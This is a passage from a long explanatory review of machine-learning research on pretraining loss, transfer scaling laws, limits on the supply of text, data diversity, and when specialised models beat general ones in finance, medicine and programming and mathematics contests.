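Models with the same pretraining loss can differ in capability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), whose experiments partly used artificial languages, larger models kept getting better at tasks after their pretraining loss had stopped falling. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the relationship between loss and capability holds across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, but only when the pretraining data stays the same.

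Which training data looks better can depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models that other researchers had trained on two collections of web text. On a question-answering task, one collection looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code. They also found that only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, performance was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly or got worse.

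In the OpenAI post, Pachocki lists the abilities that appeared as the loss on OpenAI's code fell: fluent conversation at about 0.99, productive chain-of-thought reasoning at about 0.91, and what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. (These values don't contradict Chinchilla's floor of 1.8, because code is easier to predict. Chinchilla needed about half as many bits per byte for GitHub code as for web pages.) He admits it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those points. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

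Pachocki's list is persuasive evidence that lower loss has gone along with greater capability at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that a given capability appears at a given loss. He drew it up afterwards, and it covers only one company, whose data and training methods changed along the way. Another developer's model with a loss of 0.76 on the same code might be better or worse at mathematics than OpenAI's.

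Pachocki also argues that as the loss nears its floor, smaller gains will bring larger leaps in intelligence. The formula gives this some support. Only 0.157 of Chinchilla's predicted loss is above the floor, so the 0.043 fall from ten times the data removes more than a quarter of what any predictor could remove. But this is useful only if the floor is known, and Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor, E, has a standard error of 0.03, about 70% of that fall. Pachocki says the floor for OpenAI's code is unknown.

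### How much task data pretraining replaces

Loss on general text tells the video company little about how many of its own transcripts it needs. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured something closer to that. At OpenAI, they pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on various amounts of Python code. For each one, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from random weights. They called that amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

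D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the amount of Python in hand, in characters, and N is again the number of weights. The constants here have nothing to do with Chinchilla's. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with a billion weights and a firm with a million characters of its own Python, which is around 25,000 lines. The formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × (10^6)^0.18 × (10^9)^0.38 ≈ 600 million characters

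so pretraining on English is worth about 600 times the code the firm has. A firm with a billion characters would gain more in total, about 2.1 billion, but that is only twice what it already has. And the second figure is less reliable. The law holds only while the data in hand is at most a tenth of what a model of that size needs to come within 1% of its best performance, and a billion characters may be past that point.

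| Pretraining text | Worth with 1 million characters of Python | Worth with 1 billion characters of Python |
|---|---|---|
| English | 600 million | 2.1 billion |
| Half English, half code in other languages | 2.1 billion | 4.0 billion |

The second row uses the paper's constants for a mixed corpus (k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, with β unchanged). Code in other programming languages more than triples the benefit for the first firm but doesn't quite double it for the second. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger benefit, and concluded that Python is a much better preparation for Python than other languages are.

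In this law, D_T depends more on model size than on the amount of Python. Ten times the weights multiplies D_T by 2.4, while ten times the Python multiplies it by only 1.5, so making the model ten times larger raises D_T about as much as collecting a hundred times the task data. With a fixed amount of Python, the models that started from random weights soon stopped benefiting from greater size, but the pretrained ones kept improving. This is the best quantitative support for the claim that scale can substitute for training on task data.

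The team concluded that most of the benefit was real transfer from English, not the effect of Python already in the English corpus. Before any fine-tuning, the largest models performed about as well as they would have if they had learned from Python making up 0.3% of the corpus. To test whether hidden Python was responsible, the team added that much Python to the corpus. If it had been, the addition would have roughly doubled the effective data, but it multiplied it by 4.5.

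The comparison leaves out the cost of pretraining (P in the earlier break-even formula). The study also covers only one target, Python, and measures prediction, so the team could not say whether the law extends to reinforcement learning. The law can't be relied on to give an accurate answer for an archive of interviews.

### When pretraining gets in the way

With plenty of task data, pretraining sometimes made the result worse. Hernandez and colleagues saw this in their smallest models, which had about a million weights. Given more than 100 million characters of Python, models that started from random weights beat those pretrained on English. The pretrained models stayed behind even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as should have brought a model of their size within 1% of its best performance.

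The team called this ossification. A network trained from random weights can develop in any direction, whereas a pretrained one starts with weights that suit English. A small network has little spare capacity, so it must change some of those weights to fit Python well, and apparently it cannot fully do so. The English weights are still a far better starting point than random ones when Python data is scarce, but a worse one when it is abundant.

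The team did little tuning for the pretrained models, using training settings chosen for learning English from scratch. They say that better tuning might have removed the problem and that large models might behave differently. Better tuning could plausibly have helped, since Howard and Ruder had made fine-tuning work in 2018 by changing the settings. Estimates of effective data are also unreliable in this range, because the curves for different amounts of data nearly overlap, so a small difference in loss becomes a large difference in effective data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) avoids converting loss into effective data by modelling test loss directly from the number of pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data.

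Still, the result agrees with the object detection results in the previous section, where the advantage of pretraining disappeared once there was enough task data and training time. If a task has a huge amount of its own data, pretraining on something else adds little.

### Tasks that stop benefiting

Large-scale pretraining can also stop helping when task data is scarce. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, collected more than 4,800 experiments with image models at Google, which had between ten million and ten billion weights. The models had learned to classify up to 303 million photographs. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on that pretraining task with its accuracy on some 25 other tasks, usually after training only a simple classifier on a few examples per category. They described the relationship as

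e_task = k · (e_pre)^α + e_IR

where e_task is the error on the new task, e_pre is the error on the pretraining task and e_IR is the error that would remain if a model became perfect at the pretraining task. If that last term were zero, better pretraining would eventually solve everything. For most of the tasks it was well above zero.

Performance stopped improving especially early on two tasks, identifying tissue types in microscope images of bowel cancer and identifying land use in aerial photographs. In a neural network, the lower layers respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and the upper layers respond to features specific to the training task. For the tissue images, a classifier did better with the output of the fifth or sixth layer than with that of the last. So the upper layers, where much of the later pretraining progress ends up, had learned distinctions that helped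 with everyday photographs but not with tissue.

Part of the apparent ceiling on performance came from a shortage of task data, which scaling up the same pretraining did not make up for. The error e_IR fell when the researchers provided more examples of the task, and it changed when they used a different pretraining dataset. Some images are ambiguous even to an expert, but error from that ambiguity would have stayed the same in both cases.

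It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. These networks learned from fixed category labels, which encourage a network to ignore whatever doesn't help to tell the categories apart. A network that learns to predict text can ignore much less. But Lourie and colleagues found many language tasks on which lower loss brought no steady improvement.

### The supply of human text

Chinchilla's formula assumes that a developer can always get more text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that if trends continue, training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers train smaller models on extra data to make them cheaper to run, as many now do. Some use 2,000 tokens per weight, a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim,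 Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. If model size and data should grow equally, four times the compute requires twice the text, so the growth of web text falls behind almost immediately.

The simplest remedy is to reuse the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that the standard study of this approach, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found that up to four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit falls off quickly. If demand for text doubles every year, four passes cover two years of growth.

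Kim and colleagues asked how much further a developer with unlimited compute could go with only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary methods, too many passes over the text made the loss rise because the model was memorising it, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by raising weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Larger models then did better than smaller ones again. Training several models separately and combining their predictions helped even more.

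By their estimate, the best combination of these methods does as well as ordinary training would with 5.17 times the data. They also compressed eight models into one small model that kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. In a separate test that continued training an existing model on mathematical text, their methods did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual procedure did with 73 billion.

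These are large gains, but the main experiments used one seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's data, and the figure of 5.17 is a limit that no finite computer reaches. Even if it held for the largest models, it would cover a little over two years of doubling. Those years can't be added to the two from repetition, because the ordinary training used for comparison already repeated the data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found further improvements from choosing a better batch size (how many examples the model sees between updates) and from cutting the text into different sequences on each pass. It also found that the best possible result can require so many consecutive updates that a developer with a deadline could not wait for it.

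Synthetic data, which is text produced by models or other programs, could in principle be unlimited. Villalobos and colleagues list it among the ways to keep making progress, along with transfer from fields that have more data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* examines training a model on artificial data, such as strings that follow the rules of an invented language, before training it on any human text. Developers already use synthetic text later in training, in the mid-training phase that Beren Millidge described.

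A model's own output is useful, however, only if something makes it better than what the model would normally produce. For code, a program can run the tests and discard the failures. The video company could generate ten thousand edited interviews overnight, but someone would still have to watch them to pick out the good ones.

### What perfect prediction would produce

If none of these limits applied, and N and D in Chinchilla's formula could grow forever, the loss would fall to E and the model would perfectly predict the kind of text it had trained on. Millidge thinks people were wrong to argue that this would be enough for superintelligence on the grounds that predicting everything means understanding everything. A perfect predictor of the web would reproduce what is on the web, and no superintelligence wrote any of that text.

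He imagines giving such a model the words "The solution to alignment is:" and letting it continue. Alignment is the unsolved problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Even if the model had somehow worked out a solution, it would not write it down, because on the real web those words lead to something like a discussion of how hard the problem is, and that is the correct prediction. Telling the model that the text comes from a textbook of 2050 doesn't help much, because on today's web such a text is most likely fiction or an attempt to trick a language model. Training the model to answer questions changes whose text it predicts, but the imagined author is no wiser than the people who wrote the training examples.

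A good reply to part of this is that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. It is easy to multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but very hard to predict the factors from the product. Likewise, predicting a paper's results section from its methods section would require knowledge that the researchers had to get from an experiment. A perfect predictor might therefore contain a great deal of knowledge that no author had.

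Millidge accepts that models may contain undiscovered knowledge, and he leaves open whether web text implies enough about human thinking to produce human-level intelligence. He objects that the knowledge would be hard to get out, since the model uses it only where it makes the text more probable. He also doubts that as much can be learned from text alone as the reply assumes. Many explanations can fit the same written record, and scientists choose between them by running experiments. A model cannot do this during pretraining.

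The argument is strong against relying on pretraining alone, but no leading developer still does that. It applies less to reinforcement learning, because the model can learn from successful attempts that no person wrote down. By Millidge's own account, this works only to the extent that someone or something can judge the attempts.

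## What does diversity of data add beyond quantity?

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes the number of training tokens but not their variety. Amodei told Patel that breadth matters too, giving the step from GPT‑1 to GPT‑2 as an example.

The step to GPT‑2 cannot show how much broader data contributed, because GPT‑2 was also a much larger model trained on much more text. Amodei recalls that the earlier training sets were small as well as narrow, at around a billion words. To isolate the effect of breadth, OpenAI would have had to train a second GPT‑2 on the same amount of text, all of it from novels.

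If breadth does help, it could do so for two different reasons. The first is coverage, meaning that more varied training data is more likely to include examples that resemble the test. The second is that varied data teaches general methods, because a model trained on too many problems to memorise may learn a procedure that also works on new ones. Suppose a model edits the video company's interviews well. If coverage is the reason, the web probably contained many interviews cut in a similar style, and the model may do badly on a format that nobody has tried. A general method should work on the new format too.

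### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) kept the amount of data fixed and varied only the number of tasks. They used linear regression, the problem in Amodei's story about house prices, because they could calculate the best possible answers exactly.

In their experiment, a task is a hidden set of eight coefficients, w. Each example pairs eight random numbers, x, with an output:

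y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

A small transformer read sequences of 16 such pairs that all shared the same w, and predicted each output from the pairs before it. It never received w as input, so to predict well for a new w, it had to work out the coefficients by in-context learning.

Before training, the researchers drew M sets of coefficients, or tasks, at random, and every training sequence used one of them. The main runs contained 128 million sequences whatever the value of M, so the model saw about two million sequences per task with 64 tasks and about 3,900 with 32,768.

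A model could do well in training by recall. It would store all M sets of coefficients, check how well each one fits the examples so far, and take an average in which the best-fitting sets count most:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here ŵ is the estimate of w, Eᵢ is the total squared error of stored set i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A model could also work out each problem afresh with ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

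ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs so far, y contains the outputs and I is the identity matrix. This formula makes no reference to the training tasks, so it works just as well for coefficients that the model has never met. But recall gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so training rewards recall.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved as if it were recalling them. It did as well as possible on those tasks but badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks rose, its error on new tasks fell, and with 32,768 it did about as well as ridge regression.

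The researchers found a sharper change when they gave the model two or four times as many sequences without adding tasks. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the model's predictions away from ridge regression and towards recall, which made it worse at new tasks. With 32,768 tasks or more, the extra data moved its predictions closer to ridge regression and made it better at new tasks. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

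Perhaps 32,768 tasks simply fill the space so densely that any new task is close to a remembered one. Raventós and colleagues had several reasons to reject this explanation:

- Perfect recall of the same tasks did much worse than the transformer on new ones. Recall still lost when the researchers blurred each stored task into a cloud of similar tasks and chose the best size for the clouds.
- They made new tasks by taking points halfway between pairs of training tasks. Above the threshold, the transformer did as well as ridge regression on these, and recall never did.
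- They raised the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 and then to 32. The threshold roughly doubled each time, whereas the number of tasks needed to fill the space grows exponentially.

So the transformer had learned a method, even though recalling its training tasks would have given it a lower training error. The reason is not fully clear, but a limited ability to memorise seems to be part of it, since a smaller transformer crossed the threshold with only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold, although it made the predictions worse. Training the smaller model four times as long did not move its threshold, so a lack of time to memorise is unlikely to be the explanation. A larger network may therefore need more varied data before it generalises, at least up to a point, because widening the main model further made no difference.

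The new tasks were still linear, had the same number of coefficients as the training tasks, and came from the same random distribution. The model learned a method for one family of problems, and the experiment does not show whether that would help with a different family. The result is even harder to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them, so no one can say whether the web is above the threshold for editing interviews.

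### Which kinds of variety matter

The number of tasks is only one aspect of diversity. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) examined several others using a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence contained eight labelled characters, followed by one more for a transformer to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the label or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label. The researchers then tested the model on new characters with randomly assigned labels, which it could work out only from the earlier examples in the sequence.

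The model learned to look back through the sequence only if the data had two properties. Characters had to come in clusters, with the one in question appearing several times in the same sequence. There also had to be many different characters, each fairly rare. Ordinary text has both properties. A guest's surname might appear forty times in one interview and nowhere else in the corpus, so looking back through the transcript is far more useful than memorising the name.

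In-context learning improved when the number of characters increased from 100 to 1,600, and improved again when rotating and flipping the images brought the number to 12,800. Giving a character several possible labels also helped. Using more varied drawings of each character helped too, which surprised the researchers. The variation helped because it interfered with memorising more than with in-context learning.

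When every character was equally common, models that became better at learning from context became worse at remembering labels. The researchers got both abilities in one model by making each character's frequency inversely proportional to its rank, so that a few characters were very common and most were rare. The model then memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Word frequencies in human languages follow roughly the same pattern, so balancing a corpus to make every topic equally common might remove something useful.

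Data was not enough by itself. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same sequences, never did better than chance on new characters.

### Aiming the data at the test

In both experiments, the researchers invented the tasks, so they could distinguish a model that had learned a method from one that had seen something similar in training. That is much harder to do with web text.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) studies the effect of selecting pretraining text that resembles particular tests. A team at Apple trained over 500 language models for the study. The team took example questions from a set of benchmarks and compared each one with ten million web documents. A document scored highly if it was among the closest matches to any single question. The team then trained a simple classifier to recognise high-scoring documents and used it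 to select the top-ranked tenth of a much larger collection.

They did this once for ten standard benchmarks and once for 39 others. Each model in the table has 7 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so only the choice of text differs.

| How the team selected the text | Average score on the ten standard benchmarks | Average score on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| An existing quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
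| Resemblance to the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Resemblance to the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |

Without any data selection, the model scored 63.3 on the ten standard benchmarks. Selecting data for those benchmarks raised the score by 3.2 points, and selecting it for the other 39 raised the same score by 1.7. On a second collection of web text, the gains were 2.6 and 1.7 points. More than half of the benefit remained when the team selected data for different tests. But the model that did best on the ten benchmarks did worst on the other 39, so some of its advantage was specific to the tests its data was selected for.

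Selecting text to target more benchmarks eventually raised scores on the ten standard benchmarks, which were not among the targets. Going from one target to five made no difference, but scores rose steadily as the team added more of the 39. Both explanations can account for this. With more targets, the team may select text that teaches more general skills, and is also more likely to include a benchmark that resembles one of the ten.

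Aiming at a single benchmark can make a model narrow. In shorter training runs, a model aimed only at PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, scored 82.6 on it but only 27.0 on MMLU, where guessing would get 25. A model aimed at all ten benchmarks scored 81.3 on PIQA, about one point lower, and 48.9 on MMLU, almost 22 points higher.

Mixing sources did not always help, however. Selecting text that resembled a set of mathematics questions gave an average score of 60.4 on the ten benchmarks. Targeting that set together with five other sources, including Wikipedia and GitHub, gave 59.6. Targeting GitHub alone gave only 52.3, less than the 56.0 for text with no target, so including GitHub probably lowered the mixture's score.

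The best amount of variety also depended on how much compute the team used. They compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the text. The strictest filter worked best at around 10²⁰ training operations, but the team's fitted curves favoured keeping 30% at 10²³. They summarised the trend as

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25

where F is the percentage of text to keep and C is the number of training operations. Ten times the compute raises F by a factor of 1.8. If the trend continued, a developer with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations would keep everything, but the team warns that the formula may fail as F approaches 100%. The trend also assumes that model size grows along with the amount of training. When the size stays fixed and only the training gets longer, the best filter loosens much more slowly.

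Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, tested how much it helps to match the training data to the test at a very small scale. They used transcripts of speech that cameras recorded in children's homes. Each training set contained 100,000 words from the homes of 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. They trained small language models on these sets and tested them on other speech from the same group of children.

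Models trained on data from more children predicted this speech better. In the study's fitted trend, loss fell by about 0.36 bits per word as the number of children rose from one to 18. But the number of children explained only 67% of the variation between training sets, while the similarity between word frequencies in the training and test data explained 93%. This suggests that coverage accounts for most of the benefit, since a training set from more homes usually matches a test set drawn from all of them more closely.

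Feng and Frank also trained a separate model on speech from each of 16 children's homes. Each model predicted speech from its own child's home much better than speech from the other homes, by 0.77 bits per word on average. About 95% of that advantage came from words that a model had not seen in training, which made up only 6% of the test. Many of these were presumably names and household expressions. Six to twelve months later, the advantage had shrunk to about 0.46 bits.

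Variety helped less with grammar. In tests where a model had to prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one, Feng and Frank found no clear benefit from including more children in a 100,000-word training set. With 250,000 words, one version of the test showed a small benefit and others did not. Models this small may have had too little text to learn general rules, however varied it was. Feng and Frank controlled the number of children but did not separately control how closely each training set matched the test, and they do not claim that a closer match caused the better predictions. They also did not test speech from a home that contributed nothing to training, which would be the best way to tell general learning from coverage of the test material.

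### The cost of sharing one network

Variety can also harm performance through negative transfer. One cause is that tasks with little in common compete for the same limited set of weights.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much training on many tasks could raise or lower the loss. Suppose a network learns k tasks that have nothing in common and divides its N weights equally between them. Each task gets N/k weights, so the extra loss from limited size rises from A/N^α to k^α · A/N^α. With 26 tasks and the corrected α of 0.348, it becomes 3.1 times as large. If the tasks instead had everything in common, each could use the whole network and learn from all 26 datasets, and the extra loss from limited data would fall by a factor of 26^0.366, or about 3.3. Real tasks fall between these extremes, and the constants come from language models, so they would not hold exactly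 elsewhere.

Conflict between tasks is another cause, and adding weights cannot always fix it. The same line followed by the same silence might appear in an advertisement and a long interview, and an editor would cut the silence from the advertisement but leave it in the interview. If nothing in the input shows which kind of video it is, no model can get both right.

Jooyeon Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models for Atari*, compared world models trained on a single Atari game with one trained on all 26, to measure how much performance is lost by sharing a model across games. World models predict what will happen next in a game after each action. Kim had 100,000 recorded steps for each game, about two hours of play.

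In each of the four games Kim compared, the single-game model made smaller prediction errors than a shared model of the same size. He attributes this to the shared model having to spread its capacity over 26 games. Making the shared model larger reduced its errors, but the single-game models still made smaller ones.

Sharing did have one clear advantage. Once the shared model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger never increased its error on any game, up to about 1.2 billion weights. When Kim trained on one game at a time, larger networks overfitted in six of the 26 games, meaning that they fitted the recordings better but predicted new play worse. In two other games, performance got worse with size before it improved again.

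The shared model had also trained on 26 times as much data as any single-game model, so this result doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the same problem as with GPT‑1 and GPT‑2. Kim therefore ran a small test with the total fixed at 100,000 frames, using Amidar, a maze game in which large networks overfit. With Amidar alone, error rose when the network grew from 12 to 24 layers. When Kim replaced half of the Amidar frames with frames from a shooting game called Assault, error on Amidar kept falling until the network had 48 layers. Using frames from Gopher instead, another game in which large networks overfit, delayed the rise in error much less.

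So variety can delay overfitting without any extra data, and some games do this better than others. Kim calls these results preliminary, since he tried only two mixtures. Overfitting later also doesn't mean that the shared model beats the best single-game model, which might be smaller.

### General methods or coverage?

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, states the coverage explanation mathematically. He proves that a model can reach the lowest possible training loss only if it distinguishes all the situations that its training data treats differently. Confusing situations that the data treats alike does not increase the loss. If transcripts record a thoughtful silence and an awkward one in the same way, a model could predict the transcripts perfectly without telling the two silences apart, but it would then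 make noticeable mistakes when editing footage for the video company.

Dalla Riva tested the theory only on very small models. The theory describes the minimum that training requires a network to learn, but a network can learn more. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, recalling the training tasks would have minimised the training loss, but the transformer learned ridge regression instead.

The importance of coverage seems to depend on what a test measures. The Apple team calculated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to match one trained on text aimed at the ten benchmarks. It would need 10.4 times as much for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 times as much for WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The team suggests that scientific facts are concentrated in particular documents, whereas evidence about how language works is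 spread throughout ordinary text. Feng and Frank's results fit this pattern, since training on the right homes helped greatly with unfamiliar words but hardly at all with grammar.

Coverage therefore probably explains most of what breadth adds to a model's knowledge of facts and vocabulary. The case for general methods is stronger for skills, but the clearest evidence comes from regression problems and handwritten characters, where the new tasks belonged to the same family as the old ones. The Apple results are consistent with general methods also playing a role in real text, since more than half of the benefit remained when the target changed. But some of that remaining benefit could come from similarities between the two sets of benchmarks, so the results don't show how much general methods contribute.

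The two explanations also overlap, because training data must cover a family of tasks before a model can learn a method for that family. GPT‑2 could continue a list of house prices it had never seen, but the web contains many lists in which one number depends on another. Amodei hopes that a wide range of RL environments will make models generalise, as broad text did. On this evidence, that hope is reasonable for new tasks that resemble the training tasks in structure, but the outcome is much less certain for unfamiliar kinds of work.

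If the video company trained a model on ten thousand hours of a single talk show, the model would probably be good at that show's style. A model trained on the same number of hours from a thousand programmes would have a better chance of picking up a new host's style from a few examples, as long as enough of those programmes were interviews.

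## When do specialised models still beat general ones?

Direct comparisons between specialised and general models rarely isolate the effect of specialisation. The general model is usually newer and larger, its developer seldom discloses how much compute its training used, and outsiders cannot check whether its training data included the test questions. Most of the specialised models also started as general models and were then trained further on their own domain.

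### Finance and medicine in 2023

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg described a language model it had trained from random weights for financial work. According to *BloombergGPT* (2023), the training data contained 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion from general public collections, so almost half of it was not specialised. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the model's size at about 50 billion weights and its training cost at $2.67 million.

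OpenAI released GPT‑4 in the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared its scores with those published for BloombergGPT and with those of small models that other researchers had trained on examples of each task. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100. The last two rows give accuracy, and the others give F1, which penalises both missed answers and false ones.

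| Task | GPT‑4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment in news and microblogs | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Finding relations in company filings | 47 | not tested | 56 |
| Calculations from financial reports | 78 | not tested | 69 |
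| Calculations over a conversation | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT‑4 beat BloombergGPT in four of five comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT‑4 is larger, though OpenAI has not published its size. GPT‑4's training data may also have included some of these public datasets.

Comparing BloombergGPT with three older general models, its contemporaries, is a better test of what the financial text contributed. The largest, BLOOM, had 176 billion weights. BloombergGPT beat the best of the three by 22 points on sentiment in news and microblogs, by 7 on conversational calculations and by 3 on headlines. On the other two tasks, the gap was about a point or less. So training on financial text helped, but the next generation of general models improved by more than that on most tasks.

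The small models did better against GPT‑4 than BloombergGPT did. They beat GPT‑4 on headlines, names and relations, where the answer must fit a fixed set of labels, but did worse on calculations, which require reasoning. The best model at finding names was a conditional random field, an older statistical method, which scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements. When trained on general text instead, it scored 17, well below GPT‑4 with no examples. The test had only 98 samples, but the drop is too large to be due to the small sample size.

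In medicine, the leading specialised model in 2023 was Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned on medical questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to beat it using GPT‑4 without fine-tuning. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, the largest investor in OpenAI, which makes GPT‑4. On MedQA, a set of questions styled on the American medical licensing exam, their method scored 90.2% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. Across nine benchmarks, GPT‑4 scored higher on eight and tied on one.

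People often cite this as a win for prompting alone, but the method, called Medprompt, uses a good deal of task data:

1. GPT‑4 works through the benchmark's training questions and writes out its reasoning for each. The program discards any question that GPT‑4 gets wrong.
2. For each test question, the program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt, together with GPT‑4's reasoning.
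3. GPT‑4 answers five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

This is task-specific learning that happens only in the input. With five fixed examples and none of the other steps, GPT‑4 scored 81.4% on MedQA. It lost to Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine benchmarks, tied on one and led on the other by 0.1 points. GPT‑4 was therefore slightly worse than the specialised model without those steps, and the task's own training questions helped to put it ahead.

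The method did not need medical expertise. GPT‑4 scored 86.9% when the examples in its prompt used its own reasoning and 83.8% when they used reasoning written by clinicians. The same procedure raised scores by 7.3 points in fields such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, about as much as in medicine. It also needed fewer model calls than Med-PaLM 2's most elaborate procedure, which made 44 per question. Nori and colleagues kept a fifth of each benchmark hidden until the end and scored slightly higher on that part, so they had not tuned the prompts to the test. They could not rule out that the questions were in GPT‑4's pretraining data.

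Specialised pretraining had been more useful a few years earlier. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) says it was crucial when models were small. This is consistent with the law of transfer described above, in which general pretraining replaces more task data as a model grows.

### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI ran a similar contest between two of its own systems. The specialist, o1‑ioi, was a version of its reasoning model o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the preparation consisted of more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and a strategy, designed by people, for choosing which programs to submit.

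The strategy split each problem into the parts that the judges score separately and generated 10,000 programs for each part. It ran the programs on test inputs that the model had written and grouped those with identical outputs. It then ranked the groups and, starting with the hardest part, submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

On problems from the competition site CodeForces, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised it to 1807, and the hand-made strategy then raised it to 2214, so the strategy contributed about three times as much as the training. OpenAI's next model, o3, reached 2724 without the strategy.

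The olympiad results help explain the difference. In the live competition, o1‑ioi scored 213 points, and a gold medal needed about 360. When OpenAI later let it submit 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362, so it could evidently write many of the right programs but was not good enough at picking them out. o3 scored 396 under the normal limit of 50 programs per problem. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs from o3 for each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. o3 had also learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster solution.

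So a learned way of checking answers beat a hand-built one, as we would expect from Sutton's essay. But o3 had also been trained with RL on code, and had more RL than o1‑ioi, so this result doesn't show a generalist beating a system that had practised the task. OpenAI also tested o3 after the event, using a version with newer training data, although a search of that data found none of the olympiad problems.

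After a better general model made one specialised system obsolete, other teams still used hand-made strategies and specialised training on the better models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA again generated large numbers of programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. With this method, gpt‑oss‑120b, a general model that anyone can download, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also specialises the model itself, with fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning, RL on programs that a computer can test, and repeated correction of its answers.

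Mathematics followed a similar course. In July 2024, two DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours.

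The two years had different problems, and neither company published the compute it used, so the seven-point difference is not a precise comparison. DeepMind had trained the 2025 Google model by RL on mathematical reasoning and gave it a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems. AlphaProof had also started from a pretrained language model. The clearest change was that the later systems no longer needed a separate program for geometry or a person to translate the questions.

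### Two studies of clinical tools that disagree

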